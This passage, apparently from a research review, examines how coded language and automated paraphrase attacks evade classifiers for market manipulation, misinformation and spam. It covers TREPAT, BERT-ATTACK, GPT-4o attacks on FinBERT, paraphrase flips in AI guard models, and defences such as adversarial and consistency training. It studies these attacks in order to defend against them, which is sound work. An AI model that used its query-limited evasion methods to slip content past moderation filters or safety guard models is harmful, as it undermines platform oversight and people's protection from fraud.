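Examples matter even more for decoding. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 to define slang from Incels, a misogynist forum. Human experts judged 44.7% of its definitions correct when the prompt contained only the word and a general description of in-group language, and 90.3% when it contained ten example posts and fuller instructions that named the forum. In detection, where models had to decide whether a word was in-group slang at all, example posts generally raised recall but lowered precision.

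A model can badly misinterpret a code word without enough context. Llama 3.3 interpreted "roping", forum slang for suicide, as forming romantic relationships. In *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025), Qwen-VL misinterpreted the drug euphemism "7" as morphine.

Private chats are harder still. An insider-trading ring may use "flight" only a handful of times, and if its members never mention tips in plain words, Zhu and colleagues' program has no sentences from the chat to blank out. An investigator could supply sentences about tips from other sources, but the model would still have few examples of how this group uses "flight". Giving a program more of the conversation can help, but when Song and colleagues gave JEDIS up to three sentences on either side, its precision rose and its recall fell significantly. They attribute the lower recall to errors in the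 automatically labelled training data.

### When the innocent meaning is more common

Carpenter and colleagues also collected 5,895 tweets containing "smack", which can mean heroin but usually means to hit. Only 28 were about opioids. A keyword list that included "smack" would flag all 5,895, and about 0.5% of those flags would be correct. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets, 25 of them correctly, for a precision of 83%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 of the 28 but flagged 72 tweets, so its precision was 38%.

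GPT-5 wrongly flagged five innocent tweets, a false positive rate of 0.09%, and Gemini wrongly flagged 45, a rate of 0.8%. That small difference matters because innocent tweets outnumbered the others by about 210 to one. Some of these false alarms are debatable, since the human annotator had marked all five of GPT-5's and 25 of Gemini's as "unsure".

If p is the share of messages with the hidden sense, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

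precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Coded reviews make up 11.6% of the Chinese benchmark because Wan and colleagues searched for them. When they read 5,391 restaurant reviews without preselecting them, only 19 (0.35%) were coded. DeepSeek-V3.2's benchmark scores imply a false positive rate of about 3.1%. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 reviews if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

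| Share of reviews that are coded | Coded reviews found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% (benchmark) | 9,181 | 2,742 | 77% |
| 1% | 790 | 3,072 | 20% |
| 0.35% (unselected reviews) | 278 | 3,092 | 8% |

At the natural rate, about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. The real result could be better, because more than a fifth of the benchmark's innocent reviews were included only because they resembled coded ones in the search. The false positive rate would still have to fall below 0.28% for even half of the alarms to be correct.

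The promoter's "portfolio rebalancing" combines several of these problems. Cantreader handles only single words, and Zhu and colleagues' program lists only single words as candidates, so neither would find the phrase. A version of Cantreader that handled phrases would still struggle on the forum described earlier, because only ten of the 1,000 posts mentioning portfolio rebalancing came from promoters and the phrase's embedding would mostly reflect the other 990.

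A model that judges each post separately avoids this averaging. With DeepSeek's error rates from the Chinese reviews, it would catch about eight of the ten promoters and wrongly flag about 31 innocent posts, far fewer than the keyword list's 990. Even so, about four out of five flagged posts would be innocent.

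## Automated rewording and the accuracy it costs

Researchers rarely have enough disguised messages from real evaders to test a classifier thoroughly, so they write programs to reword texts. Such a program can reword hundreds of texts and count exactly how often the classifier's output changes. Counting how often the meaning stays the same is much harder, and many published success rates depend on how strictly the researchers checked this.

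### How a program searches for a rewording

Most attack programs begin by finding the words that the verdict depends on. A common method deletes one word at a time and sends each shortened text to the classifier. The importance of word i in a text x is then

I(i) = s(x) − s(x without word i),

where s is the classifier's score. The program proposes replacements for the most important word, rejects any that change the meaning too much, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the classifier still flags the text, the program moves on to the next word. It stops when the verdict changes or when it has used up its attempts.

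The table shows an invented search that starts from the promoter's blunt message, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Text sent to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Buy this token now, before the price triples | 0.83 |
| The same without "buy" | 0.55 |
| The same without "triples" | 0.70 |
| The same without any one of the other six words | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| "Consider" in place of "buy" | 0.58 |
| "Consider" in place of "buy" and "rises" in place of "triples" | 0.46 |

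"Buy" has an importance of 0.28 and "triples" 0.13, so the program replaces them in that order and succeeds after 11 queries. Eight of those queries were for deletions, and a 700-word article would need 700 queries for deletions alone.

Programs differ mainly in where they get their replacements. TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2020, picks synonyms whose embeddings are close to the original word's. BERT-ATTACK uses the language model BERT to generate words that fit the sentence. Newer programs use a large language model to rewrite whole phrases or sentences, which can also change the grammar and word order.

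### Checking that the meaning survived

"Consider this token now, before the price rises" is weaker than the original. The promoter's followers would probably still buy, but a reader who doesn't know the promoter might see only a suggestion. An attack program has to check automatically whether a rewording keeps the original meaning, usually with a similarity score.

BODEGA, the benchmark that Przybyła and colleagues built for misinformation classifiers, includes two such scores in its measure of success:

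BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the rewording changed the classifier's verdict and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that estimates how well two sentences agree in meaning. Character similarity depends on how many single-character edits separate the two texts. Both similarities run from 0 to 1. The score is the product of all three values, so a rewording that changes the verdict with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72, and one that leaves the verdict unchanged scores 0. The benchmark reports the average over all attacked texts.

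The BODEGA study gives an example in which replacing "approaching" with "coming" preserves the meaning of a false warning about radioactive dust. Other small edits change the meaning. In a fact-checking test, BERT-ATTACK changed the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to say 1987, which made a true claim false. The two versions have almost perfect character similarity because they differ by only one digit. If the classifier accepted the first version and rejected the second, it was right both times, but the benchmark still recorded a successful attack. In another test, BERT-ATTACK changed a claim about Sleipnir, the eight-legged horse of Norse myth, to say that it has six legs.

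Such cases inflate success rates. If an attack changes the verdict on 60% of texts but only half of those rewordings keep the meaning, an evader could use it on 30%. The character score can understate success, because it is lower for a faithful paraphrase that uses different words. "Portfolio rebalancing" shares few letters with "buy", so BODEGA would give the promoter's disguise a low score however well followers understood it.

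Human judges are the best check, but few studies use them on more than a sample. Automatic measures are a poor substitute. They agreed poorly with human judgement in an earlier competition based on BODEGA, according to Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*.

### Misinformation classifiers and a limit of 50 attempts

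The best programs in that competition sometimes sent a classifier several thousand queries to disguise one text. A social network would probably block an account that tried this. Przybyła and colleagues therefore designed a program called TREPAT to work with 50 attempts per text, within the 10 to 100 posts a day that they estimate platforms allow.

TREPAT splits a text into fragments, has a language model rephrase each one, and breaks every rephrasing into separate changes. One model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT can apply the three changes singly or together: "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent". At each stage it keeps the five versions that lower the classifier's confidence most and adds further changes to those.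 A simpler version of TREPAT uses the complete rephrasings instead.

The researchers tested both versions on BODEGA's four tasks. In three of them, the classifier looks for propaganda in single sentences, rumours in Twitter threads, and hyperpartisan writing (extremely one-sided political reporting) in whole news articles. In the fourth, fact-checking, it compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The table shows how often each attack changed the verdict of a BERT classifier trained for the task.

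| Task | Average length in words | Texts attacked | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, complete rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 416 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 405 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 415 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 400 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

Limited to 50 queries per text, BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it used them all deleting words to find the important ones. A modified version that chose words at random changed 11% of the classifier's verdicts. With 250 queries per text, a word-replacement attack designed for unlimited queries began to show an advantage. A low success rate can therefore result from a tight query limit as much as from a robust classifier.

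For propaganda, complete rephrasings changed far more verdicts than separate changes did, but their successful texts had an average semantic similarity of only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for separate changes. Their BODEGA score was also lower (0.16 versus 0.23). Comparing only the number of changed verdicts would therefore favor the method that more often lost the meaning. For news articles, however, complete rephrasings had a similarity of 0.90 and the better BODEGA score.

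The attacks were untargeted and covered every text in each set, credible or not, so these percentages are not evasion rates. In the propaganda data, for example, only about 29% of the texts contain propaganda.

TREPAT also received the classifier's confidence after each attempt, an advantage most real evaders lack. Przybyła and colleagues kept this feature deliberately so that platforms could test their own filters with the program, while outsiders who see only "accepted" or "rejected" could not use it directly.

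The attacker did not need a powerful language model. The researchers compared six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the smallest gave the best results for rumours and news articles. Changing the style of the text helped more than using a larger model. Informal rewriting worked best on news and encyclopaedia text, and formal rewriting worked best on tweets. This suggests the classifiers had partly learned the usual style of each kind of source.

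### What the human judges compared

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful rewordings. Each pair had one rewording from TREPAT and one from the strongest competing program for the same task and classifier. The linguists chose the version that better preserved the original meaning and, separately, the one that sounded more natural. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version for meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, and for naturalness in 40% to 59%. Fact-checking was the only task where they more often found the competitors' versions more natural.

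The judgements were fairly subjective. On pairs where both linguists made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness, compared with 50% expected by chance. The comparison also doesn't show how many rewordings were good enough to use. For example, a version that turns Sleipnir's eight legs into "eight hooves!" is closer to the original than one with six legs, but it still reads oddly. Correcting the success rates in the table would require a separate judgement of whether each rewording kept the meaning.

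TREPAT tested very few euphemisms. The language models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms unprompted, but Przybyła and colleagues found that these strayed too far from the original and didn't suit its style. Most were filtered out because TREPAT rejects changes that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text. The results therefore describe ordinary paraphrase, the kind of disguise that semantic models should handle best.

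### Small and large classifiers

BODEGA includes classifiers of very different sizes. The smallest is a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions. BERT is larger, and the two largest are built on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller Gemma has nearly 20 times as many parameters as a standard BERT. This table shows how often two attacks changed each classifier's verdict.

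| Task and attack | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, BERT-ATTACK | 47.6% | 34.6% | 40.9% |
| Propaganda, TREPAT with complete rephrasings | 75.5% | 56.3% | 73.3% |
| Fact-checking, BERT-ATTACK | 33.3% | 30.9% | 31.9% |
| Fact-checking, TREPAT with complete rephrasings | 79.0% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| Rumours, BERT-ATTACK | 6.3% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Rumours, TREPAT with complete rephrasings | 28.9% | 17.1% | 21.7% |

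BERT withstood the attacks better than the BiLSTM in every row, so moving from the older design to a pretrained language model brought some benefit. Gemma brought no consistent further gain. It did better than BERT against complete rephrasings in fact-checking and worse in the other five rows. Przybyła and colleagues found attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT in their earlier tests, which did not have the limit of 50 attempts.

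Size may have helped so little because all the classifiers for a task learned from the same labelled examples, and a large model could therefore come to depend on the same trigger words as a small one. Fact-checking may be different because the classifier has to compare a claim with evidence, and a larger model may be better at that. The study didn't test either explanation.

### GPT-4o against two financial models

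In a 2024 working paper that later became an article in the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, Leippold and Turetken attacked two models already in wide use, FinBERT and FinGPT. The detailed results below come from *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen's review of the article.

For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that should keep the facts and the tone. The program then gives each paraphrase x′ of an original x the ratio

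r(x′) = similarity of x and x′ according to GPT-4o ÷ similarity of x and x′ according to the target model.

Suppose GPT-4o gives two paraphrases similarity scores of 0.95 and 0.93 to the original, while FinBERT's embeddings give them 0.97 and 0.60. Dividing GPT-4o's score by FinBERT's gives ratios of 0.98 and 1.55. The program ranks the second paraphrase higher because it is close to the original by GPT-4o's score but far from it in FinBERT's embedding space. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari later analysed this disagreement between two models mathematically. GPT-4o also checks that the tone is unchanged, and the program tries only the three highest-ranked paraphrases on the target.

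| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original Financial PhraseBank | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy after paraphrasing | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels changed, Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels changed, Twitter financial news | 54% | low forties |
| Labels changed, SEntFiN news headlines | 50% | low forties |

On the Financial PhraseBank, paraphrasing changed 30% of FinBERT's labels but lowered its accuracy by 26 points, probably because some of the changes corrected wrong labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found a similar figure, 31%, using different paraphrases and a different check on meaning.

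FinBERT was trained on the Financial PhraseBank, so 97.2% overstates how well it would do on new text. That training also makes the drop more surprising, because the two models lost a quarter and a fifth of their accuracy on rewordings of sentences they had been trained to label. More labels changed on the other two collections, which the review describes as new to both models. Some of those changes may also have corrected mistakes, but the review gives no accuracy figures for these collections.

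The review calls the method a "pure black-box attack" because it needs no gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Leippold and Turetken call it white-box, as does Can Türetken (2024) in *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, the master's thesis that first presented it. "White-box" fits better because the ranking uses the target's own embeddings, which a platform does not show to its users. Anyone can download FinBERT and calculate its embeddings, but someone trying to evade a private classifier would have to rank the paraphrases with a substitute model, which might behave differently.

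The thesis also points out that the method doesn't need the correct labels. An evader could therefore apply it to any text without collecting labelled examples.

The main weakness of the test is its reliance on GPT-4o, which writes the paraphrases, helps to rank them and checks their tone. If GPT-4o wrongly classifies a paraphrase as having kept the original tone, the test counts a changed label from FinBERT as an error. The test also can't show that GPT-4o would resist paraphrase better than FinBERT does, because the program discards any paraphrase whose tone GPT-4o judges to have changed, which leaves only sentences on which GPT-4o is consistent.

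### Direction words, falling losses and single triggers

Leippold and Turetken identified three patterns in the successful attacks. In the first, the paraphrase states two figures without a word such as "rose" or "fell". "Operating profit reached 566 million euros, after 515 million a year earlier" describes an increase, but a reader has to compare the numbers to see it. The two models often misclassified such sentences.

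The review opens with a different kind of example, in which a model can label "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as positive and "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" as neutral. The second sentence still has the direction words "increased" and "up", so the model may have depended on "rose" in particular, or on the percentage.

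The second pattern involves good news about bad things. A company is doing better whether it "narrowed its net loss" or its net loss "fell", but FinBERT labelled the first wording positive and the second negative. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* found the same mistake when it changed a headline about earnings that had dropped by 16% to say that losses had dropped. FinBERT labelled both versions negative.

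As described earlier, FinBERT correctly labelled a growing operating loss at Marimekko as negative, but it could have done so without understanding how "loss" and "grew" combine. A sentiment dictionary that only adds up the tone of single words could also label "loss grew" negative because of "loss", and it would then get "loss fell" wrong. FinBERT made the same mistake in these examples, even though it is a semantic model.

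In the third pattern, a single word outweighs the rest of the sentence. A forecast that sales will "be between" 950 million and 1 billion euros is neutral, but FinBERT gave a negative label to a paraphrase in which sales would "fall between" those figures. A hurried reader might also hesitate over "expected to fall", so the paraphrase is less clear than the original, although the meaning is the same.

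The two models also tended to make different errors. FinBERT often switched from positive to negative, while FinGPT mostly switched to neutral. On the Twitter data, 35% of FinGPT's positive labels became neutral after the attack, and fewer than 11% became negative on any of the three collections. The thesis's measure of error reflects this difference, reaching 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the three labels count as −1, 0 and 1, that measure treats a switch from positive to negative as twice as bad as a switch to neutral.

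tommijohnsen argues that FinGPT's errors are less harmful to a trader, because a neutral label cancels a trade and a negative one reverses it. For a filter that looks for excited promotion, however, a neutral label is enough to let the message through. A promoter would gain as much from FinGPT's cautious errors as from FinBERT's more drastic ones.

### Attacks that add text

An evader who cannot change a text can sometimes add another one next to it. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated this method against three older neural networks that predicted whether a stock would rise or fall from tweets and past prices. Using data on 88 stocks, their program copied a genuine tweet, replaced one word and added the result as a quote tweet, leaving the original in the data.

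| Model attacked | Random replacement | Best replacement found |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 19.7% |

The figures are the shares of correct predictions that the added tweet reversed. The random replacements are a useful baseline that many studies lack. More than half of the successes against FinLSTM might have happened without any search, because the model's predictions were already unstable. In a trading simulation with Stocknet, the attack cost an investor who started with $10,000 an extra $3,200 over about two years.

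The program chose replacements with similar word embeddings, which were not always good synonyms. In the paper's example, details of a company split "expected to be filled in on Tuesday" became "expected to be exercised in on Tuesday". A trading program might not detect the awkward wording, but a human follower would probably notice it. Xie and colleagues also tried replacing the original tweet with the altered copy, which worked much better. A promoter has the same advantage because they write the whole post.

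Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher success rate in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI. Their program, ChameleonAttack, succeeded in 93.4% of cases for FinBERT on tweets with a positive label, the highest of the 32 results in their main comparison. The lowest was still 84.5%, but the attack was not a test of paraphrase.

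ChameleonAttack adds a passage after the original text, which it leaves unchanged. It uses the target model's gradients to find a string of tokens that pushes the model toward the wrong answer, which requires full access to the model. The string is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent text. On the Financial PhraseBank, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time without this step and 92.5% with it, while a language model's rating of the result's naturalness rose from 1.3 to 4.5 out of 5.

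An added passage can change what a text says. If a report of higher profits gains a fluent sentence about weak demand, a negative label may then be correct. To check whether the attacked texts kept their meaning, Liu and colleagues measured their cosine similarity to the originals, which averaged 0.85. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, since the reversed drug instruction in Frias's audit scored 0.96. Liu and colleagues list the evaluation of meaning and naturalness among their study's limitations.

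Several attacks on FinBERT used sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study and attack | What changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, TextFooler | Single words, replaced with synonyms | 7% |
| Leippold and Turetken | Whole sentence, three chosen paraphrases tried | 30% |
| Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari | Whole sentence, 25 paraphrases tried | 31% |
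| Liu and colleagues, random search | Added text | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues, ChameleonAttack | Added text, chosen with full access to the model | 92.5% |

The studies selected their sentences differently and did not all define success in the same way, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between about 30% and 92.5% is large. The two results near 30% are the best available estimate of how often paraphrase alone succeeds against FinBERT. The 92.5% result shows how much more often an attacker can succeed by adding new content with full knowledge of the model.

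### From FinBERT to manipulation detectors

A sentiment model such as FinBERT classifies a text's tone, while a manipulation detector would classify whether the text is an attempt to move a price. When a paraphrase changes FinBERT's label from positive to neutral, FinBERT has misclassified the tone. The promoter's neutral message, however, might correctly receive a neutral label even though it is an attempt to move a price. The propaganda classifiers in BODEGA are closer to the promoter's case because they are meant to detect manipulative language, though in politics instead of finance.

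Wrong labels do not necessarily cost investors money either. In *From Financial Sentiment Classification to Return Predictability*, Luo (2026) adapted several language models to financial sentiment and tested whether their output predicted later returns. None of the 28 tests remained statistically significant after standard corrections, and the most accurate classifiers had no reliable advantage in simulated portfolios. FinBERT's fall in accuracy from 97% to 71% is strong evidence about how it classifies text, but the financial effect depends on what a trading system does with the labels.

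FinBERT is also a weak stand-in for current general-purpose models. *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4o, given carefully optimised instructions, outperformed it. tommijohnsen goes further and writes that "Frontier models read; FinBERT-class models pattern-match". The attack in the reviewed article can't support the claim about frontier models, because it used GPT-4o but never targeted it.

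Studies from 2026 give only partial evidence about newer models. Liu and colleagues attacked financial assistants built on general models, including Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with 8 billion parameters. One assistant's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 36.2%. The paper calls this 53.2-point drop the attack success rate, although it equals about 60% of the answers that had been right. The attack again added text, so it provides little evidence about paraphrase. Rizvani and colleagues tested several larger general models, including GPT-5, but they used look-alike characters and hidden text.

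The closest test of paraphrase on newer models is the small one by Fillies and colleagues, described earlier. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted paraphrase no better than GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from 2024.

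## Training and testing classifiers to withstand rewording

A larger model does not reliably protect a classifier against paraphrase. The main alternatives are to clean up the text before classifying it, train the classifier differently, or combine the votes of several classifiers.

### Cleaning the text first

The simplest cleaning program uses a fixed table to replace look-alike characters with ordinary ones. This was enough to stop the attack on company names in Rizvani and colleagues' trading study. Such a program doesn't help with ordinary words that have a hidden meaning, because they contain no look-alike characters to replace.

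A language model can attempt the harder cases. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode terms that TikTok users write to avoid moderation. It decoded 54 of 68 terms (79.4%) with no context. Given an example sentence for each of the 14 failures, it decoded 13 of them, which raised the total to 98.5%. It decoded odd spellings without difficulty, but without context it decoded only five of seven ordinary words with a new meaning and about 60% of the emoji.

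A live filter would probably do worse than GPT-4 did. The researchers told GPT-4 which term to decode and what kind of disguise to expect, and they refined their instructions on the same terms they used in the test. The terms dated from 2022 and had appeared in the press, so GPT-4 may have seen explanations of them. A filter would first have to notice that a word was disguised. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023) trained a model for that step. It reached an F1 of 0.88, but only on altered spellings that a program had generated.

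Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested in *ReCAST* whether decoding helps a classifier, which Fillies and Paschke had not done. They used 1,000 real Chinese text messages that people had labelled as fraud, gambling, pornography or harmless. Many of the risky messages contained disguises such as split characters, similar-sounding words and slang. All four methods in the table use the same 9-billion-parameter language model and had disguised examples in their training data.

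| Method | Correct category | Risky messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify directly | 75.8% | 79.2% | 6.8% | 0.67 s |
| Classify directly, with 20,000 extra disguised training examples | 80.6% | 85.1% | 6.4% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the plain text, then classify | 83.4% | 86.2% | 2.8% | 1.42 s |
| ReCAST | 86.6% | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.71 s |

Restoring disguised text to plain wording before classifying it helped more than extra examples did, but it doubled the delay. ReCAST avoids the added delay by having the model restore text only during training. The model first learns to mark each disguised passage, name the type of disguise and write out the plain text. It then learns to give the category directly.

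ReCAST wrongly flagged seven of the 250 harmless messages. Most of the seven were genuine notices about banking, finance or securities that contained links, amounts or strings that looked like stock codes. A filter for market manipulation would process such messages all the time.

Restoration is also less suited to euphemisms than to misspellings. If a promoter uses "portfolio rebalancing" to mean "buy", a faithful restatement such as "changing the mix of investments" leaves out the instruction to buy. Restating the phrase as "buy" would reveal the promoter's meaning but would also put the word into the posts of innocent investors. Huang and colleagues told their model to leave a passage unchanged in uncertain cases, which avoids misrepresenting those investors but also leaves the promoter's euphemism in place.

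### Training on disguised examples

Adversarial training leaves the incoming text alone and adds disguised examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The training program then minimises

(1 − α) × loss on original texts + α × loss on disguised texts,

where the loss measures how far the classifier's scores are from the correct labels. With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and a higher α gives the disguised texts more weight. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, used this formula for a detector that protects AI agents from instructions hidden in the documents they read. Adjusting α let them trade resistance to attack against interference with the agents' legitimate work.

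They also compared two sources of disguised examples. One method shifts a text's embedding in whatever direction most increases the detector's error. This takes little compute but may produce an embedding that no real sentence has. The other method uses a language model to write paraphrases, which takes more compute and tended to work somewhat better.

Salman and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training on a BERT spam classifier. The table shows the share of spam messages each classifier caught. The first column gives results for a classifier that uses only word counts. The last column gives results for a version of BERT whose training examples included inserted letters and invisible characters but none of the other disguises in the table.

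| Disguise | Word counts | BERT | BERT trained on all the disguises | BERT trained on two disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Similar word substituted | 13.5% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Space inserted in a word | 12.5% | 94.1% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Letter deleted | 10.5% | 95.2% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Look-alike characters | 13.3% | 41.3% | 99.5% | 79.7% |

Even without adversarial training, BERT withstood word substitution far better than the word-count classifier did. This strongly supports the claim that semantic models resist rewording better than keyword features, but only for mild rewording, because the attack changed only words from a list of 500 common spam terms and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. By comparison, whole-sentence paraphrases changed about 30% of FinBERT's labels.

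Look-alike characters were BERT's main weakness, and training on examples of them almost removed it. Training on only the two other disguises raised the catch rate for look-alike characters from 41.3% to 79.7%, so some of the protection carried over to a disguise the classifier had never seen. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over well only between similar disguises. However, BERT already caught at least 94% of the messages with those similar disguises before any adversarial training, so the results for them are less informative than they look.

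The full training raised BERT's false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from 15 to 41 of the 5,000 legitimate messages. Salman and colleagues call the increase marginal, but if 5% of all messages were spam, it would lower precision from about 95% to 86%.

Training on paraphrases has had mixed results. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that performed much worse on paraphrased texts. Adding paraphrased examples to its training data solved the problem, and paraphrasing those examples a second time helped little further. But in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training on paraphrases gave search-ranking models weak and inconsistent protection, and made some of them easier to mislead. This may be because the AI-text detector was tested on the same kind of paraphrase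 it had trained on, while the ranking models were tested on word swaps and inserted passages.

Training on paraphrased texts can improve a classifier, but poor paraphrases can ruin it. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) trained a paraphrasing program by rewarding it for confusing a classifier while preserving the text's meaning. Training classifiers on its output raised their accuracy on unaltered texts in 19 of 23 comparisons. But when one classifier was trained on paraphrases from either of two older programs, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.73% to 49.91%, no better than guessing. The figure was identical for both programs, so the classifier had probably started giving every review the same label.

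### Loan descriptions

In peer-to-peer lending, people borrow from other individuals online and often describe the loan's purpose in their own words. If a model uses these descriptions to predict default, borrowers have a reason to choose their wording carefully. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, found that small, neutral changes to a description could substantially alter a model's output. Rewording a description could therefore change what a borrower pays for a loan without changing how likely they are to repay it.

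Adversarial training made the models more robust without reducing their predictive performance. This may be because the wording had little to do with repayment, so ignoring it did not make predictions worse. Schwab and Kriebel also tried topic modelling, which represents a description by the subjects it covers, and found it more stable and easier to interpret. In their economic analysis, robust models priced loans more accurately, which benefited lenders and borrowers.

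The result is encouraging for other financial texts, but filtering out promotion is a different problem. A loan model can safely ignore a change of wording that is unrelated to the borrower, whereas a promotion filter would lose information by ignoring "portfolio rebalancing", because the phrase is more common in innocent posts than in promotions.

### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Adversarial training requires correct labels. Consistency training needs only groups of paraphrases, and it penalises a classifier for scoring them differently. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used the loss

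L = (|p₁ − p̂| + |p₂ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) ÷ n,

where p₁ to pₙ are the scores of n paraphrases and p̂ is a common target calculated from those scores.

A poorly chosen target can make a classifier miss messages that it used to catch. Suppose a classifier gives four versions of the promoter's message manipulation scores of 0.83, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.28, with a threshold of 0.5. If the target is their mean, 0.47, the loss is (0.36 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.19) ÷ 4 = 0.18. Training could reduce the loss to zero by moving all four scores to 0.47. The classifier would then be consistent, but it would miss every version, including the blunt one that it used to catch.

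Pinneri and Louizos saw a similar drift in guard models, which check whether an AI system's answers are safe. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Training toward the mean made verdicts more consistent, partly by pushing scores toward "safe", but accuracy fell.

They set a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score as much safer or much less safe than the rest, the target moves toward the rest. This works when the unusual score is wrong, but in the promoter's case it is correct, and the rule would probably set the target at a manipulation score of about 0.30, which is a worse target than the mean.

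The six guard models had average flip rates of 28% to 51% before the training and 7% to 25% after it. An answer flipped if at least one paraphrase of it received a different verdict from the original. The averages give equal weight to three groups of answers: those the model rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe and ambiguous. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe answers flipped even before the training. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers rose slightly for five of the six models.

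Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, and the training carried over to them only in part. The flips an evader needs, those among confidently unsafe answers, fell from 58% to 37% for the larger version of Llama Guard and from 20% to 17% for the larger Granite Guardian. But flips among confidently safe answers rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian, which means more false alarms.

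### Letting several models vote

An ensemble combines classifiers in the hope that a disguise that misleads one will not mislead the others. Salman and colleagues combined three: fastText, which represents a message by its words and parts of words; an LSTM, an older neural network that reads a text in order; and the BERT model trained on two disguises. They compared three voting rules on spam with look-alike characters, a disguise none of the models had seen in training.

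| Rule for flagging a message | Undisguised spam caught | Spam with look-alike characters caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model flags it | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| At least two models flag it | 99.2% | 48.6% |
| All three models flag it | 92.3% | 20.6% |

BERT alone caught 79.7% of the disguised spam, so the ensemble improved on it only when one model's vote was enough to flag a message. The three models individually missed 20.3%, 27.6% and 66.6% of the spam. If their errors had been independent, only 3.7% of it would have escaped all three (0.203 × 0.276 × 0.666). Instead, 11.4% did, because the models tended to fail on the same messages.

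With the one-vote rule, the ensemble wrongly flagged 2.94% of innocent messages. If 5% of messages were spam, its precision would be about 64%, compared with 86% for the single BERT model trained on all the disguises. That model also caught 99.5% of the spam with look-alike characters. An ensemble is therefore most useful against disguises its owner has not seen. Larger ensembles did worse. With seven models, the one-vote rule wrongly flagged 11.36% of innocent messages and caught only 85.0% of the spam with look-alike characters.

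A keyword list would add no useful vote on the promoter's neutrally worded message, and several semantic models could all misclassify it if they were all trained on the same blunt examples.

### Guarantees over synonym lists

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed, so some researchers try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. If each word in a ten-word message has four listed synonyms, the message has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible versions, including the original. Checking them all is impractical, and longer texts have far more versions.

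A lexicon scores each word separately, so the lowest possible score can be found without testing every combination of synonyms, by adding up the lowest weight available at each position. In a neural network the words affect one another, so one group of methods calculates, layer by layer, the range in which the network's values must lie whichever synonyms the evader chooses. If the whole range of the final score is above the threshold, no combination of the listed synonyms can change the classification.

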